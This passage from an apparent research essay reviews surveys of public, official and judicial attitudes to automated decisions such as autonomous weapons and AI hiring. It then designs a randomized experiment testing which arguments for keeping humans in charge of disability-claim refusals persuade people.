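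Most of these researchers also collected their data before conversational AI became part of ordinary life, so many participants had to imagine what a machine decision would be like. Familiarity could reduce people's dislike of such decisions if they come to feel that programs understand them, or increase it if they have bad experiences with automated customer service. The review by Qin and colleagues pooled research from many years, so it doesn't show which is happening.

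### What polls on human control measure

Opinion polls seem to show that the public already holds the norm. In late 2020 Ipsos surveyed adults in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The question mentioned that the United Nations was reviewing autonomous weapons, explained how they differ from drones whose targets humans choose, and asked how people felt about using autonomous weapons in war. About three in five were opposed and a fifth in favour.

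Ipsos also asked opponents to choose their reasons from a list. Two-thirds agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable. This is a rare direct comparison between something like dignity and accountability, and more opponents chose the reason closer to dignity. But the respondents had already said they were opposed, and choosing a reason from a list doesn't show that it persuaded them.

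In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked about 11,000 Americans whether they favoured or opposed employers using AI for various tasks. Seventy-one per cent opposed AI making the final hiring decision and 7 per cent favoured it, while only 41 per cent opposed AI reviewing applications. Forty-seven per cent thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants in the same way, and 15 per cent thought it would be worse. Many people must therefore have opposed AI making the final decision without believing that humans would treat applicants more consistently.

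These majorities are still weak evidence of a norm. Someone who tells a pollster that she opposes AI in hiring may mean that it is wrong, or only that she expects it to work badly. She also answers without having to weigh the drawbacks, such as that keeping officials might mean waiting four months for a decision instead of a week. Better evidence would be people criticising an agency for automating refusals even when it saves them money, and expecting their neighbours to do the same.

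Answers also depend on the circumstances a question describes. Michael Horowitz (2016) found that Americans became more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups might do so, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. He concluded that claims about the public's view of such an unfamiliar technology should be modest. His findings also limit the use of polls as evidence of the "public conscience" in the Martens Clause, since public opposition that weakens when a rival acquires the weapon would restrain few governments.

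### Officials and judges

Governments adopt norms, so the public's reasons may matter less than those of officials. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2021) surveyed 690 local officials in the United States and found more support for self-driving vehicles than for autonomous surgery. Officials who had used ride-hailing apps were more favourable to the vehicles, which suggests that experience influences officials' views. The survey didn't test whether arguments for human control persuade officials.

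Judges seem to share some of the public's unease. Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave 933 American trial judges accounts of road accidents. The judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human driver in the same accident, and treated the injuries it caused as more serious. But judges have to justify their rulings with law. A judge who dislikes an automated refusal can cite a constitutional right to dignity or a statutory right to be heard, but not a vague feeling that a machine shouldn't decide. An argument that persuades few members of the public could therefore still be useful in court.

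Officials' public statements offer some evidence about their reasons. Brazil's president vetoed human review because of its effect on companies and credit. The diplomats discussing autonomous weapons kept accountability in their principles but removed the reference to ethics from their final text. In the Ipsos poll, however, opponents chose the moral objection more often than accountability. The reason with the widest public appeal may therefore be the hardest for governments to accept, probably because it would forbid more. Carpenter's focus groups suggest that leading advocacy groups also have their own preferences, so an issue can have public support and still lack a sponsor.

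### The missing experiment

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to read the arguments from dignity, the right to be heard or ministerial responsibility and then asked them all about the same decision, though such a test would be fairly simple. The weapons experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues came closest, but it treated dignity as a worry that some participants have, rather than giving people the argument and seeing whether they changed their minds.

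Everyone would read about an agency that plans to let software refuse disability claims without an official looking at them. Each participant would then read one of five short texts, chosen at random:

- no argument, only neutral details about the agency
- accuracy: software makes mistakes that leave sick people without money
- dignity: someone who understands what a refusal will do to a person's life should decide it
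- the right to be heard: a claimant should be able to put her case to someone who can change the result
- ministerial responsibility: a minister must be able to explain the refusals to parliament and correct them.

Half of each group would also learn that the software wrongly refuses 3 eligible people in every 100, while officials wrongly refuse 8. Participants in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* doubted the algorithm even though the story described it as highly accurate, so the researchers would need to give figures and check that people believed the figures.

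The important result is how much each argument adds to support in each half. Suppose 50 per cent of people who read no argument want an official to decide, compared with 60 per cent of those who read the dignity argument. After they learn that the software makes fewer mistakes, the figures fall to 35 and 45 per cent. Support has fallen overall, but the dignity argument still adds ten points. If support among those who read the accuracy argument also started at 60 per cent but fell to 36, that argument would have added ten points before and only one afterwards, as expected of an expiring argument.

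Researchers should ask separately about the case-by-case and institutional readings of the norm. If ministerial responsibility raised support only for the institutional reading, averaging the two answers would make its effect look weak. They should also ask whether an agency that broke the rule would deserve criticism, and whether people would accept a longer wait to keep officials making the decisions. Asking again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

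A vivid paragraph about dignity could persuade more people than a dull one about ministers because it is better written. Several writers could draft different versions of each argument, and supporters of each argument could check that it was presented fairly. The dignity text must also avoid suggesting that software makes mistakes, or people's responses would partly reflect concerns about accuracy.

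The experiment would need roughly 8,000 people, 800 in each of its ten groups. About 400 per group would give a good chance of detecting an argument that moves opinion by a fifth of a standard deviation, but detecting that the argument loses all of that effect once people learn about the software's accuracy takes about twice as many. Online panels can supply 8,000 members of the public in a few days.

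Officials and judges are much harder to recruit. With 690 officials in ten groups of 69, the researchers could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation, which is larger than the gap between human and machine judges in the bail experiment. A study of officials would therefore need fewer groups. The researchers could leave out the accuracy argument and tell everyone that the software makes fewer mistakes, since officials will be most tempted to automate when it does.
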